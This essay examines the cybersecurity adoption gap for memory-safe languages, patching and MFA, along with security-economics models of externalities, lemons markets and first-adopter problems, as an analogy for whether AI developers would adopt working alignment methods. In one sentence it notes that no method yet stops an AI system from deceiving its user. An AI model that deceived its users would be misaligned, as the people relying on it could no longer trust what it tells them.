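# The cybersecurity adoption gap as an analogy for AI safety techniques

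## The adoption gap: three known defences and the question they raise about AI safety

The adoption gap in cybersecurity is the time between specialists knowing that a defence works and most people having it. The term can also mean the share of users who still lack the defence on a given day. Three defences show the gap. Memory-safe programming languages rule out a large family of software flaws, prompt patching closes flaws that attackers already know about, and multi-factor authentication (MFA) makes a stolen password much less useful. Specialists understood each of them for years, in some cases decades, before most organisations used it.

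Researchers are looking for ways to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and most of the debate is about whether such methods exist. The cybersecurity record suggests that even a working method could go unused.

### What the defences do

A running program keeps its data in neighbouring slots in the computer's memory. CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partner agencies, compares a memory error to a request for item 11 from a list of ten. Languages such as C and C++ leave it to the programmer to check for such requests. If the programmer forgets, the program reads or overwrites whatever comes next in memory. For example, if a clinic's booking program sets aside 64 characters for a patient's name and someone sends 300, the extra 236 overwrite the data stored next to it. In the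 worst case, that data includes the address of the next instruction to run, and overwriting it gives the sender control of the program.

A memory-safe language, such as Rust, Java or Go, automatically checks the request against the length of the list and blocks it if it runs past the end. The 300-character name then produces an error message, or at worst a crash, and the attacker gets no further. The language also stops a program from using a slot that it has already given up. But CISA points out that Rust programmers can mark code as "unsafe" to bypass some of the rules, and that nearly every program in a safe language still relies on older libraries in C or C++.

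Now suppose that the clinic's supplier wrote the program in C and has just found the flaw. It issues a patch, a software update that fixes the flaw, perhaps with a single line that rejects any name over 64 characters. A clinic that installs the patch is safe from this attack, but one that doesn't is in more danger than it was the day before. Anyone can now compare the old version with the new one, notice the added length check on the name field, and work out what to send, a technique called patch diffing. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes the patch as a roadmap to the bug. It uses "patch gap" for the period when some machines have the fix and others lack it. The WannaCry ransomware attack came during this gap, 59 days after Microsoft's fix in 2017. Risk also usually rises as soon as a flaw becomes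 public, because more attackers then start writing tools to exploit it, according to *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), the patching handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

MFA helps stop someone who logs in with a stolen password, which neither good code nor prompt patching can do. It asks for the password plus something else, such as a code, a device or a fingerprint. If a clinic's receptionist uses the same password on a shopping site and that site leaks it, a thief can type it into the clinic's login page but cannot produce the code on her phone. Some forms of MFA are much stronger than others. CISA's *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* (2022) treats codes sent by text message as a last resort, partly because criminals can trick a phone company into moving a number to their own SIM card. Codes from an app avoid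 that problem, but a user can still type one into a fake login page. Phishing-resistant MFA, such as a security key, prevents this too, because its proof of identity does not work on a fake site. CISA still considers any MFA better than none.

### The question about AI

An alignment method is a technique meant to make an AI system behave as its developers and users intend. In one well-known method, people compare pairs of answers from a chatbot, and the developer trains it to give more answers like the ones they chose. A bounds check is a rule that stops a program from reading past the end of a list, and no alignment method yet provides a comparable rule that stops an AI system from deceiving its user.

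Suppose someone published a method that solved the AI safety problem, anyone could use it, and independent tests confirmed that it worked. Would frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, use it if nobody made them?

The answer is not obvious, because the method would probably take extra money or time, or make the AI system perform worse. Researchers call this burden on the developer the alignment tax. If the method added three months to a model's development and left it slightly worse at programming, a rival could skip the step and release first. Customers would notice the delay and the weaker programming, but they might not be able to notice the added safety. Nobody can run this experiment with AI yet, but something like it has happened in cybersecurity more than once.

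### Five things that "adopted" can mean

The answer from cybersecurity depends on when a defence counts as adopted, and people use "adopted" to mean at least five different things.

The loosest test is whether someone has invented the defence. By that test, memory safety is very old. *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety*, by twenty-one specialists from universities and industry, traces type-safe languages and hardware memory protection back almost to the first computers. A stricter test is whether the defence is available, meaning that anyone who wants it can have it in products they already own. According to CISA, the major browsers, operating systems and smartphones supported WebAuthn, the main standard for phishing-resistant MFA, by October 2022.

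A defence can be available without being switched on. On its advice page for the public, CISA tells people to look through the security settings of their most-used accounts and opt in to MFA wherever they find it. People need that advice only where MFA is off by default. A rule may also require a defence, as the US Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to use phishing-resistant MFA. A separate question is whether the defence covers the systems an attacker would choose.

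These can be far apart, as in an invented firm with 1,000 user accounts. Its policy has required MFA on all of them since January 2021, and by the end of 2022 it has MFA on 950. Of the other 50, 49 belong to warehouse scanners and meeting-room screens that work only inside the building. The last is a maintenance account with administrator rights, which a contractor uses twice a year on an old remote-access server that does not support MFA. In the spring of 2025 criminals find the contractor's password in a leaked list, log in from abroad, copy the customer files and lock the originals. The firm then shuts the server down.

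How large was the firm's adoption gap on the day before the break-in?

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accounts that the policy covers | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
| Accounts with MFA switched on | 950 of 1,000 (95%) |
| Administrator accounts open to the internet, with MFA on (the firm has five) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Can a password alone let an outsider in? | Yes |

The gap is zero if measured to the date of the policy, about two years if measured to 95% adoption, and more than four years if measured to the closing of the last way in. All three figures are correct, but the 95% figure is the one to use for judging whether staff will put up with MFA, and the bottom row is the one for judging whether the firm was safe.

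A high adoption percentage makes a defence look stronger than it is, even when every account matters equally. If a thief holds the passwords to 14 accounts picked at random, and 95% of all accounts have MFA, the chance that at least one of the 14 lacks it is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. Real attackers do better than random picking because they target accounts with more access. CISA notes that every organisation has a few accounts with unusual privileges, and recommends protecting those first.

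Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that passes claims and payments between American pharmacies, doctors and insurers, suffered a real breach of this kind. Witty (2024), the group's chief executive, described it to the Senate Finance Committee in *Testimony of Andrew Witty*. On 12 February 2024, criminals used compromised credentials to enter a remote-access portal that had no MFA. They moved on to other systems, took data, and released ransomware nine days later. Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024) reports that UnitedHealth required MFA company-wide, and that Change's own experts had published articles in 2022 urging the health-care industry to strengthen its security. Witty is an interested party, but he had little reason to invent a lapse like this. A survey of MFA policies alone would have counted UnitedHealth as an adopter.

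Patching has the same difficulty. Souppaya and Scarfone give the example of an organisation that leaves 10% of its machines unpatched. It may have a serious problem if those are its most important machines, but it may be using its effort sensibly if they are the least important. They recommend sorting the figures by the importance of both the machine and the flaw, and illustrate this with a table for an imaginary organisation. Its staff take an average of 5.2 days to fix critical flaws on the most important machines and 80.4 days to fix minor flaws on the least important ones.

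AI developers could produce the same confusion without intending to mislead. A company might apply an alignment method to the chatbot it sells and skip it on a more capable model that only its own staff use. It could then report, truthfully, that the method covers every customer.

### Why a gap does not prove a market failure

A market failure occurs when individually sensible decisions produce a worse result for the group than it could have had. One cause is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who made the decision. Another is information asymmetry, in which the seller knows a product's quality and the buyer does not. This can produce a lemons market, in which buyers will not pay for quality they cannot see, and good products are driven out. A third is the first-adopter problem, in which a defence is worthwhile only once many others use it, so nobody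 wants to go first. Liability, the legal duty to pay for a harm one has caused or failed to prevent, is one way to make decision-makers bear the costs they impose on others.

Many specialists think that a failure of this kind explains the slow spread of security. *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety* makes this argument about memory safety. Memory errors have accounted for about two-thirds of critical vulnerabilities in every major software platform for more than two decades. Vendors see little demand for a fix, can accurately say that they follow current industry practice, and pay few of the costs when things go wrong. Security writer Bruce Schneier's 2021 essay *What Will It Take?* argues more broadly that secure systems existed decades ago but lost out in a market that did not reward security.

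Slow adoption alone cannot establish this. Secure systems may have lost in the market for the reason Schneier gives, or because they were expensive or awkward to use. Each of the three defences has drawbacks, so some of the delay is what a careful organisation would choose.

The main obstacle to adopting memory-safe languages is existing code. Companies have billions of lines of C and C++, and replacing all of it is probably impossible in practice. CISA expects a move to safer languages to take years of planning and significant investment. It also warns that automatic memory clean-up in some of these languages causes unpredictable pauses, which can matter on small embedded devices. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (June 2025) calls these languages the most comprehensive mitigation for memory flaws. But the joint guide it announces, as quoted in ITPro's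 *Want to build more secure software?*, accepts that other languages "remain practical necessities" in some places.

Souppaya and Scarfone describe a trade-off that every organisation faces when patching. Installing a patch quickly gives attackers less time, but installing it untested is more likely to break something the business depends on. Sometimes no patch is available because the vendor has not finished it or has stopped supporting the product. Where human safety depends on the equipment, its maker may insist on long testing first, and an owner who patches without the maker's approval may lose the warranty. CISA concedes that some older systems cannot support phishing-resistant MFA, and that an organisation may be unable to train and enrol all its staff at once.

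Measured from the invention of safe languages, the adoption gap for memory safety is many decades long. But *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety* argues that strong memory safety became practical to deploy widely only in about the last decade, in forms that a company can add to its existing software piece by piece. Measured from then, the gap is much shorter, and much of the earlier delay seems to have happened because the technology wasn't ready.

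Immaturity and bad incentives are not always separate explanations, because a defence can stay crude and expensive for years when nobody has a reason to pay to make it cheaper. For example, CISA says a system may lack phishing-resistant MFA because its vendor has not yet made the work a priority. This is a technical obstacle for the customer but a business decision for the vendor, which might have chosen differently if customers had asked for the feature or a court had ordered it to pay damages.

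If security defences spread slowly because they were costly and half-finished, the lesson for alignment is to build cheap methods that work well. But if they spread slowly because the people deciding whether to adopt them did not bear the losses, even such methods might go unused.

The most useful evidence for whether weak incentives or immature technology delayed adoption comes from cases where the incentives changed and the technology stayed much the same. If a law, an insurer or a large customer changes who pays for a breach, and organisations then adopt a defence they had ignored for ten years, technical immaturity cannot fully explain the delay. The change in adoption would show only that incentives mattered. Whether the defence was worth having needs separate evidence, because a rule can push organisations into a poor defence as easily as a good one.

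## Externalities, hidden quality and the rush to market: the economic account of 2000 to 2006

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, argued that computer insecurity was due at least as much to perverse incentives as to technical flaws, and that economists already had names for most of those incentives. The common view in the field around 2000, as he described it, was that insecurity was a technical problem that better firewalls, mathematical proofs for security protocols and better tools for spotting intruders would eventually solve.

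The argument grew out of a dinner Anderson had in May 2000 with Hal Varian, an economist at Berkeley. In *Security Economics* (2012), Anderson recalls that the two talked in Varian's car for about an hour afterwards, and that the 2001 paper drew about 17 listeners at its conference. Anderson and Varian organised the first workshop on the subject in June 2002. By the time Anderson and his Cambridge colleague Tyler Moore reviewed the field in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), it had about a hundred active researchers. They started from the observation that a system is especially likely to fail when the person guarding it is not the person who suffers from the failure.

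### Who pays when security fails

Anderson's original example was the cash machine. Suppose that a customer denies making a £200 withdrawal, but the bank's computer shows that it was made with her card and PIN. In the United States, the bank had to refund her unless it could prove that she was cheating. That rule followed Judd v Citibank, in which the judge rejected the bank's claim that its system could not be wrong, on the grounds that no customer could disprove such a claim. British banks made the same claim and generally got away with it. When customers complained, the banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

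American banks therefore paid for fraud that British banks could pass on to their customers. Anderson found that the British banks, despite having less incentive to prevent fraud, spent more on preventing it and still suffered more of it.

Anderson's evidence came out of a 1992 case in which hundreds of British customers sued their banks over "phantom withdrawals" and their side hired him as an expert. For *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), he interviewed former bank employees and criminals, analysed victims' statements and searched the published literature. He illustrated the difference in spending with the hardware security module, roughly a PC in a safe, which handles PINs so that the bank's own programmers never see them. In *Liability and Computer Security* (1994), he reported that British banks used these modules, while most American banks just encrypted PINs in ordinary software. Salesmen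 had told him that only 300 of at least 1,000 American processing centres had bought modules by late 1990.

Anderson's first explanation for why the banks with less to lose bought more protection was that they wanted it for use in disputes. A British bank could point to its module when a customer complained. An American bank had to refund the customer anyway, so a module would give it only the actual protection, which American banks generally didn't think was worth paying for. British bankers said that the American rule would bring an avalanche of false claims, but American banks put their losses from lying customers at only about $15,000 per bank a year.

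This explains the spending but not the fraud. Varian suggested in 2000 that the fraud was a case of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the damage. British bank staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, so they became careless. Anderson had already noted in 1993 that dishonest employees had little reason to fear being caught, and that banks kept no central record of complaints that could have revealed a pattern. The banks noticed that most disputed withdrawals happened near the customer's home or work, and took this as proof that the customer had been careless. But an employee who stole a card at the local branch would probably use a nearby machine too.

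The comparison comes close to separating incentives from immature technology. Banks in both countries had similar machines and could buy the same safeguards, but the rules about who paid for fraud differed. The estimates of how often errors occurred are weak. A British minister said in 1992 that errors affected at most two transactions in three million. During the lawsuit the banks' figure rose to one in 34,000, and Anderson's own guess was one in 10,000. This uncertainty makes the claim that Britain had more fraud harder to check than the claim about who bought which equipment. The equipment was also only part of the spending, since some American banks paid for cameras at their cash machines.

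More recent figures show a similar pattern. Moore's *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs* sorts the losses reported to the FBI by who usually bears them. In 2023, frauds for which banks and other intermediaries usually pay, such as card fraud, cost $628 million across about 383,000 reports. Frauds for which the victim usually pays, such as fake investments and fake invoices, cost $11.5 billion across about 300,000 reports. Moore argues that banks work hard to stop the frauds they pay for, and criminals move to the others. But part of the difference would exist whoever was liable, because a fake investment can take someone's life savings, while a stolen card soon hits its limit. Victims whose banks refunded them may also not report the fraud to the FBI.

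Banks and their customers have contracts, but Varian was interested in losses that fall on strangers. In early 2000, attackers took over many ordinary computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic until the sites stopped working. In his *New York Times* column that June, *Managing Online Security Risks*, Varian asked why people did not do more to protect their machines. As Anderson retells the argument, someone might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect his own computer, but would hardly spend $1 to stop it from attacking Amazon or Microsoft.

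This is an externality. Suppose that attackers use 10,000 home computers to shut down an online shop for a day, and the shop loses $1 million. Antivirus software at $20 per computer would have prevented the attack for $200,000. Buying it would have left the shop and the owners $800,000 better off in total, but each owner $20 worse off. People do buy antivirus software that stops a virus from wiping their own disk, though it costs the same $20 and may be no better technically. If Varian is right, a cheap, mature defence can go unused because it protects people other than the buyer.

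Varian's argument was mostly theory, and his dollar figures were illustrations. (In Anderson and Moore's version, the owner would pay $20 to save his disk.) The best evidence for it in the early literature came from car theft. In a longer version of their survey, Anderson and Moore cite a 1997 study by Ayres and Levitt of Lojack, a hidden device for tracing stolen cars. Once enough owners in a city had it, car theft fell sharply for everyone, including those who had not bought it, because dealing in stolen cars had become too risky. The study shows that a security purchase can have large effects on other people, but not how many owners would have bought Lojack if they had received the whole benefit.

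### Quality that buyers cannot see

Even a buyer who would bear the whole loss has to know which product is safer in order to choose it. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars to describe what happens when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Anderson and Moore give a version with 100 cars for sale in one town. Fifty are good and worth $2,000 each, and fifty are "lemons" worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which is which, but the buyers don't.

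A buyer who picks a car at random has an even chance of getting a good one, so the most he should pay is the average value, $1,500. But an owner who sells a good car at that price loses $500, so she keeps it. Suppose ten owners of good cars stay in the market anyway because they are moving abroad. Only ten of the sixty cars for sale are now good, so the average value is about $1,167. Buyers notice that most of the cars are bad and lower their bids, and the ten begin to drop out. The price ends up near $1,000, with only lemons for sale. Even a buyer who would gladly pay $2,000 for a good car and an owner who would gladly sell one can't agree on a price, because every lemon owner would make the same promises.

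The same problem can arise with software. Suppose two booking systems for clinics look the same on screen, and both brochures promise strong security. One supplier spent an extra $400,000 finding and removing security flaws, or $400 for each of its 1,000 customers. The other skipped this work and charges $400 less. A clinic might well think a lower risk of a break-in was worth $400, but it can't confirm that the more expensive system offers one, so it buys the cheaper system. The careful supplier must then drop the extra work from its next version or lose customers. In Akerlof's town the good cars still exist and their owners keep driving them, but in the software market nobody makes the more secure product.

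Akerlof's sellers also know which cars are good, while software vendors often do not know how secure their own products are. Anderson and Moore call this "even worse than a lemons market". A calculation in Anderson's 2001 paper shows why a vendor cannot find out by testing. The example is a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find one bug a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year will find about 10,000, but the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only 1%. (The paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would take 100 million hours, but the defender would probably miss the attacker's bug either way.) A real vendor would know even less than this defender, because it would not know that the program had a million bugs.

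Ignorance on both sides causes a different problem from Akerlof's. If the owners couldn't tell good cars from lemons either, none of them would have a reason to hold back, and all 100 cars would sell for $1,500. But no owner would pay for a new gearbox, because it wouldn't raise the price. The software market probably has both problems. A vendor knows whether it skipped the security testing, which is the kind of hidden quality Akerlof described, but it doesn't know how many flaws remain after the testing it did.

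An obvious remedy is for an independent body to inspect and certify the product. Anderson thought this had gone wrong because of who paid the inspectors. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme, the government evaluated products that it was going to rely on itself. Under a later European scheme, and then the international Common Criteria, vendors hired commercial laboratories, so they could look for the one that asked the fewest questions or charged the least. Anderson wrote that the Common Criteria had not worked satisfactorily in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had been involved in. This is one expert's experience, and disputed cases are the most likely to have gone badly.

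There is better evidence about website certificates. Anderson and Moore report a comparison by the researcher Benjamin Edelman, who found that about 3% of websites were malicious, but about 8% of those certified by one large vendor were. A visitor who looked for the certificate was therefore more likely to land on a malicious site than one who ignored it. This is probably because dubious companies have more to gain from a certificate than reputable ones, so they are keener to buy it.

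Edelman's figures show that a market can fail to signal quality, but they don't show that clinics or banks would have paid for secure software if they could have recognised it. Anderson applied Akerlof's argument to software by analogy, and could cite frequent industry complaints that bad security products drove out good ones. Researchers also suggested new ways of measuring security, such as a market in newly discovered flaws. If a flaw in one program sold for $50,000 and a flaw in its rival for $500, buyers could tell roughly which was harder to break. Two companies, iDefense and TippingPoint, were already buying flaws by 2006, but they did not publish their prices.

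### Why vendors shipped first and fixed later

Even a vendor that could prove its product was secure might ship it before the security work was finished, because software markets greatly reward early entrants. Anderson gave three reasons. A program becomes more useful as more people use it, since they can exchange files and other companies write add-ons for it. The first copy may cost millions to make and the next almost nothing, so a company with many customers can undercut a company with few. Switching to another product is also expensive for customers.

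Anderson's *Economics* (2020), a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, illustrates the cost of switching software with a firm whose 100 employees each use a $150 copy of Microsoft Office. The firm could save $15,000 by moving to a free program. If retraining the staff and converting the files costs less than that, the firm will switch, and if it costs more, Microsoft can raise its price. A company's customers are therefore worth roughly what it would cost them all to leave, so signing them up before a rival does is very valuable.

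Operating system vendors also had to please software developers. Strict security rules make developers' work harder, because programs need permission to do certain things. Microsoft was competing with Apple for developers in the 1990s, and it shipped Windows 95 and 98 with little or no security support. Windows NT had proper access controls, but Anderson says they were often irrelevant because most programs ran with administrator privileges. He quotes the "Microsoft philosophy" of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Anderson thought this approach was perfectly rational, though cynics attributed it to Bill Gates's character.

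An example with invented figures shows why. Two companies are racing to sell the first program of its kind. The one whose program becomes the standard will earn $100 million, and the other will earn $10 million. If a company ships now, it has a 50% chance of winning, but it will spend $5 million on repairs, and the flaws will cost its users $30 million. If it tests for six months first, it avoids both costs, but its chance of winning falls to 20%.

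| Choice | Expected earnings | Cost of repairs | Expected result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship now | $55 million | $5 million | $50 million |
| Test for six months | $28 million | none | $28 million |
| Ship now, and pay for the users' losses as well | $55 million | $5 million, plus $30 million to users | $20 million |

The company ships now even though it knows about the flaws and how to remove them. If it had to pay for its users' losses, it would test first. The race to market causes harm here only because others bear part of the cost.

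Companies rushing to market can also leave security work to their users. In the mid-1990s Microsoft and Netscape, which were competing for the browser market, adopted SSL, a system for secure connections to websites. It left users to decide whether to trust a website's certificate, which most people can't judge, and Anderson says this led to all kinds of phishing. A rival system called SET would have made the banks issue a certificate to every customer who wanted to shop online, which would have cost the banks too much.

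The evidence for this mechanism is a set of case histories that Anderson explained after the fact. He finds the same pattern of weak security at first and stronger security later in IBM's mainframes, telephone exchanges and the Symbian phone system. But new software tends to have more bugs than old software for purely technical reasons, so one would expect security to improve with time even without this mechanism.

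Microsoft's behavior after it had won the market is more useful evidence. In the early 2000s its customers became so annoyed about security that Gates halted development until all the engineers had taken a course in secure coding. Microsoft then invested in better testing and regular patches, and exploitable flaws continued to become fewer and shorter-lived in later versions of Windows. At least some of the earlier insecurity was therefore a choice. Better tools for finding flaws must also have helped. Anderson notes that some of the new protection served Microsoft's own business, citing the security researcher Peter Gutmann, who found that much more effort had gone into protecting premium video than into protecting users' credit card numbers.

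### The weakest effort, the total effort and the best effort

Security often depends on the efforts of many people and on how those efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described an imaginary island, Anarchia, where each family maintains its own stretch of the flood wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so the island's safety depends on the family that does the least work. He contrasted this with a city under missile attack, where the best defensive shot decides the outcome. Varian added a third case, in which the outcome depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, and applied all three to computer systems.

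| What security depends on | Example in software | Who sets the level | What happens when more people join |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakest effort | Writing code, where one careless programmer can leave a fatal flaw | Whoever has the least to gain for the cost | Security tends to fall |
| The total effort | Testing, where every tester may find something | Whoever has the most to gain for the cost, while the others free-ride | Security tends to rise |
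| The best effort | Design by one outstanding security architect | The champion | Security rises only if a newcomer is better than the champion |

One participant can end up paying for the total effort. Suppose three companies rely on the same free program, and a failure would cost the largest company $1 million and the others $50,000 each. The largest company pays for testing until another dollar of testing would save it only a dollar. At that point another dollar would save each of the others only five cents, so they pay nothing and still benefit from the testing. A fourth company would pay for more testing if it had more at stake than the largest one. If it had less at stake, it would also pay nothing, and the amount of testing would not fall.

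In the weakest-effort case, the participant who cares least sets the level of protection for everyone. If the three companies share a network that an intruder can enter through whichever company is least protected, the other two gain nothing by spending more than that company does. Adding a fourth company can't raise the level of protection, and will lower it if that company cares even less than the others.

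Even if nobody free-rides, the number of programmers and testers strongly affects how likely software is to contain flaws. If each programmer has a 1% chance of leaving a serious flaw, a team of ten has a 90% chance of producing a program without one, and a team of 100 has a 37% chance. If each tester has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw, ten testers have about a 10% chance of finding it, and 100 have a 63% chance. Anderson and Moore conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer, but better, programmers.

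This is the most purely theoretical of the four mechanisms. Varian derived his results from a model in which everyone independently chooses how much effort to make. Anderson reports that by the early 2000s Microsoft had more test engineers than software engineers, as Varian's results imply it should, but a company might also need many testers because it has written a lot of bad code.

The model helps explain why a firm can have MFA on 95% of its accounts and still be easy to break into. The 95% measures total effort, but an intruder needs to get through only the weakest point, as happened at Change Healthcare.

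It also suggests that memory-safe languages are unusual. The language does the checking, so safety depends much less on the most careless programmer and much more on the best effort, that of the specialists who built the language. In 2001 Anderson briefly mentioned a similar way that defenders might overcome the disadvantage he had calculated in his million-bug example. If half of the security-critical bugs were stack overflows, a type of memory error, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) might remove them all at once.

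## When refusing a sound defence is rational: cost models and the first-adopter problem, 2002 to 2009

Varian's computer owner spends too little on security because the benefit goes to strangers. Judging an amount too little requires knowing the right amount, which doesn't cover every defence that works. Even a company that bore every loss itself would turn down some effective defences because they would cost more than they saved. The best-known way of finding the right amount comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), by the University of Maryland professors Gordon and Loeb.

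### How much a careful firm would spend

The vulnerability, v, is the chance of a breach if the firm spends nothing more on security. The loss, L, is what a breach would cost the firm, so vL is its expected loss. Spending an extra amount z lowers the chance of a breach from v to a figure given by a "breach function." The firm should keep spending until another dollar would cut its expected loss by only a dollar.

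Gordon and Loeb assumed that each dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and that no amount of money removes the risk completely. They studied two families of such breach functions, v/(az + 1)ᵝ and vᵃᶻ⁺¹, where a and β describe how much protection a dollar buys. In both families the best spending is at most vL/e, or about 37% of the expected loss vL.

Suppose that a firm has a 50% chance of a breach (v = 0.5), that a breach would lose it $1 million (L), and that spending z dollars on security reduces the chance to v/(az + 1), with a = 0.00001 per dollar. The first $50,000 cuts the chance from 50% to 33%, which is worth $167,000 to the firm. The next $50,000 cuts it to 25% and is worth $83,000. The best amount to spend is (√(avL) − 1)/a, or about $124,000, which reduces the chance of a breach to about 22%.

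Now suppose the firm holds the records of 40,000 people, each of whom would lose $100 in a breach, or $4 million in total. If the firm had to count these losses, L would be $5 million, and the firm would spend $400,000 to bring the chance of a breach down to 10%.

| Firm spends | Chance of a breach | Spending plus the firm's own expected loss | Spending plus everyone's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
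| Nothing | 50% | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| $50,000 | 33% | $383,000 | $1,717,000 |
| $124,000 | 22% | $347,000 | $1,242,000 |
| $400,000 | 10% | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| $900,000 | 5% | $950,000 | $1,150,000 |

Left to itself, the firm spends $124,000, which minimizes its own total cost. Spending $400,000 would be best for everyone together, so the externality causes the firm to underspend by $276,000. Spending $900,000 would be wasteful even counting outsiders' losses. At $400,000 there is still a one-in-ten chance of a breach, so a breach alone doesn't prove that a firm spent too little.

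Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, calculated a limit on this kind of underspending. In their extended model, counting outsiders' losses raises optimal spending by at most 37% of outsiders' expected loss. That expected loss is $2 million here, so the limit is about $736,000, well above the actual gap.

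Under the model, a firm should sometimes leave its weakest system alone. Gordon and Loeb pointed out that extremely vulnerable information may be so expensive to protect that a firm does better to concentrate on moderately vulnerable information. In their second family, vᵃᶻ⁺¹, with the same a and L as before, a firm with a 50% chance of a breach should spend about $179,000, and one with an 80% chance should spend about $260,000. A firm with a 90% chance should spend nothing, because even its first dollar would cut the expected loss by only 95 cents.

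The 37% ceiling does not hold for every function that meets Gordon and Loeb's conditions. They proved it for their two families and left the general case open. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives counterexamples, starting with threats that a firm can remove entirely for a fixed price. If $500,000 would eliminate the risk in the example, and the early dollars bought more protection than the later ones, the firm might spend close to $250,000, or half of its expected loss. A small adjustment makes this function meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions. By dropping one technical condition about smoothness, Willemson also found cases in which the firm should spend almost its whole expected loss, because each dollar buys nearly the same protection and almost all of them are worth spending if the first one is.

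Willemson also noted that there is no reason to think that any function in the two original families describes a real system. Nobody had measured how much a given firm's risk fell with each dollar, so the 37% comes from the shape of the chosen curves. The model treats the attacker as fixed, too, although better security makes attacks more expensive. The more reliable lesson is that a well-run firm will turn down some defences that work, and more of them if other people bear part of the loss.

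### Users who were right to ignore the advice

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, did a similar calculation for ordinary users, for whom security mainly takes time. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, thought users had good reason to choose weak passwords and ignore warnings, while security specialists tended to blame laziness or tools that were too hard to use. Everyone who follows a piece of advice spends time on it every day, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, the average loss is six minutes per user a year. Advice that takes more than about a second a day then uses more time than it saves, even if it always works.

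Users were supposed to choose long passwords with odd characters, change them often and use a different one on every site. Herley and a colleague had estimated that the average user had 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords, each used on about four sites. Using a different password on every site would mean remembering about four times as many. Yet the rules would give users little protection from the main threats, because a fake login page or a program that records keystrokes captures a strong password as easily as a weak one. Length also matters little if the website locks the account after a few wrong guesses, because a six-digit PIN can then be enough.

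To estimate the value of all this advice, Herley divided PayPal's total fraud, which he calculated at $8.8 million a year, among its 70 million users. That came to about 13 cents each, or roughly one minute's pay at the American minimum wage. This is his weakest figure. He wrote down a fraud rate of 0.41% as 0.49%, a small slip, but he also took it as a share of PayPal's revenue. Payment companies often quote fraud as a share of the money they process, and if this rate was quoted that way, the loss per user would be many times larger.

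The phishing calculation is stronger. Users were taught to check web addresses, at first for misspellings such as "paypa1.com". Criminals then put the real name in the wrong place, as in "www.paypal.com.evil.com", so users also had to learn which part of an address shows who owns the site. Herley estimated American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online, which is less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage. If each of those adults spent a minute a day checking addresses, their time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage. The time victims spent sorting out the fraud was worth about $96 million.

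Users usually didn't lose even the 33 cents. American rules limited a customer's loss to $50 if she reported an unauthorised transfer within two days, even if she had written her PIN on the card, and major banks promised to refund everything. Rules of this kind gave American banks a reason to control cash-machine fraud, but they left customers with little reason to help.

Herley's third case was the warning a browser shows when something is wrong with a website's certificate, which is supposed to prove the site's identity. He found no evidence that these warnings had ever saved a user from harm. Almost all of them appeared on legitimate sites whose certificates had expired or were set up badly. Phishing sites rarely used certificates, and the few that did had valid ones.

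The certificate case also shows a problem with his method. Herley suggested that attackers avoided certificates so as not to set off a warning, so the warnings may have prevented some attacks without ever being triggered by one. A calculation based on the harm that still happens leaves out the harm a defence deters. It also leaves out harm to strangers, such as an attack launched from an infected home computer. When Herley asked what a user risked by reusing a password, he considered fake sites and dishonest employees, but not outsiders stealing a website's whole list of passwords.

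Herley did not say that strong passwords were useless, and he admitted there was little data on how often most attacks succeeded. His argument works best against defences that need everyone's attention every day. A patch that installs itself overnight, or a language that checks memory automatically, takes almost none of the user's attention, so his arithmetic gives no reason to refuse it.

### Defences that nobody wants to adopt first

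Some defences would benefit every user if everyone adopted them, but would not benefit a lone adopter. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) modelled this first-adopter problem with users who each compare the cost of adopting with a benefit that grows as others join.

Suppose 100 firms could each install a secure messaging system for $1,000, and each would gain $20 for every other firm that had it. If all of them installed it, each would gain $1,980 and be $980 better off. But the first firm would pay $1,000 and get nothing, and the tenth would get only $180. The system starts to pay for itself only after 50 firms have it, so if each firm waits until the purchase is worthwhile, none ever buys. Past this tipping point, the rest would buy it without encouragement. Ozment and Schechter assumed that early connections are worth more than later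 ones, which lowers the tipping point but doesn't necessarily remove it.

The problem is worse for defences that prove who sent a message. If Bob's email program can check signatures and he gets an unsigned message from Alice, it might be a forgery, or Alice might not sign her messages yet. If Bob accepts unsigned mail, forgers can still reach him and he gains almost nothing. If he rejects it, he misses mail from everyone who hasn't adopted the system.

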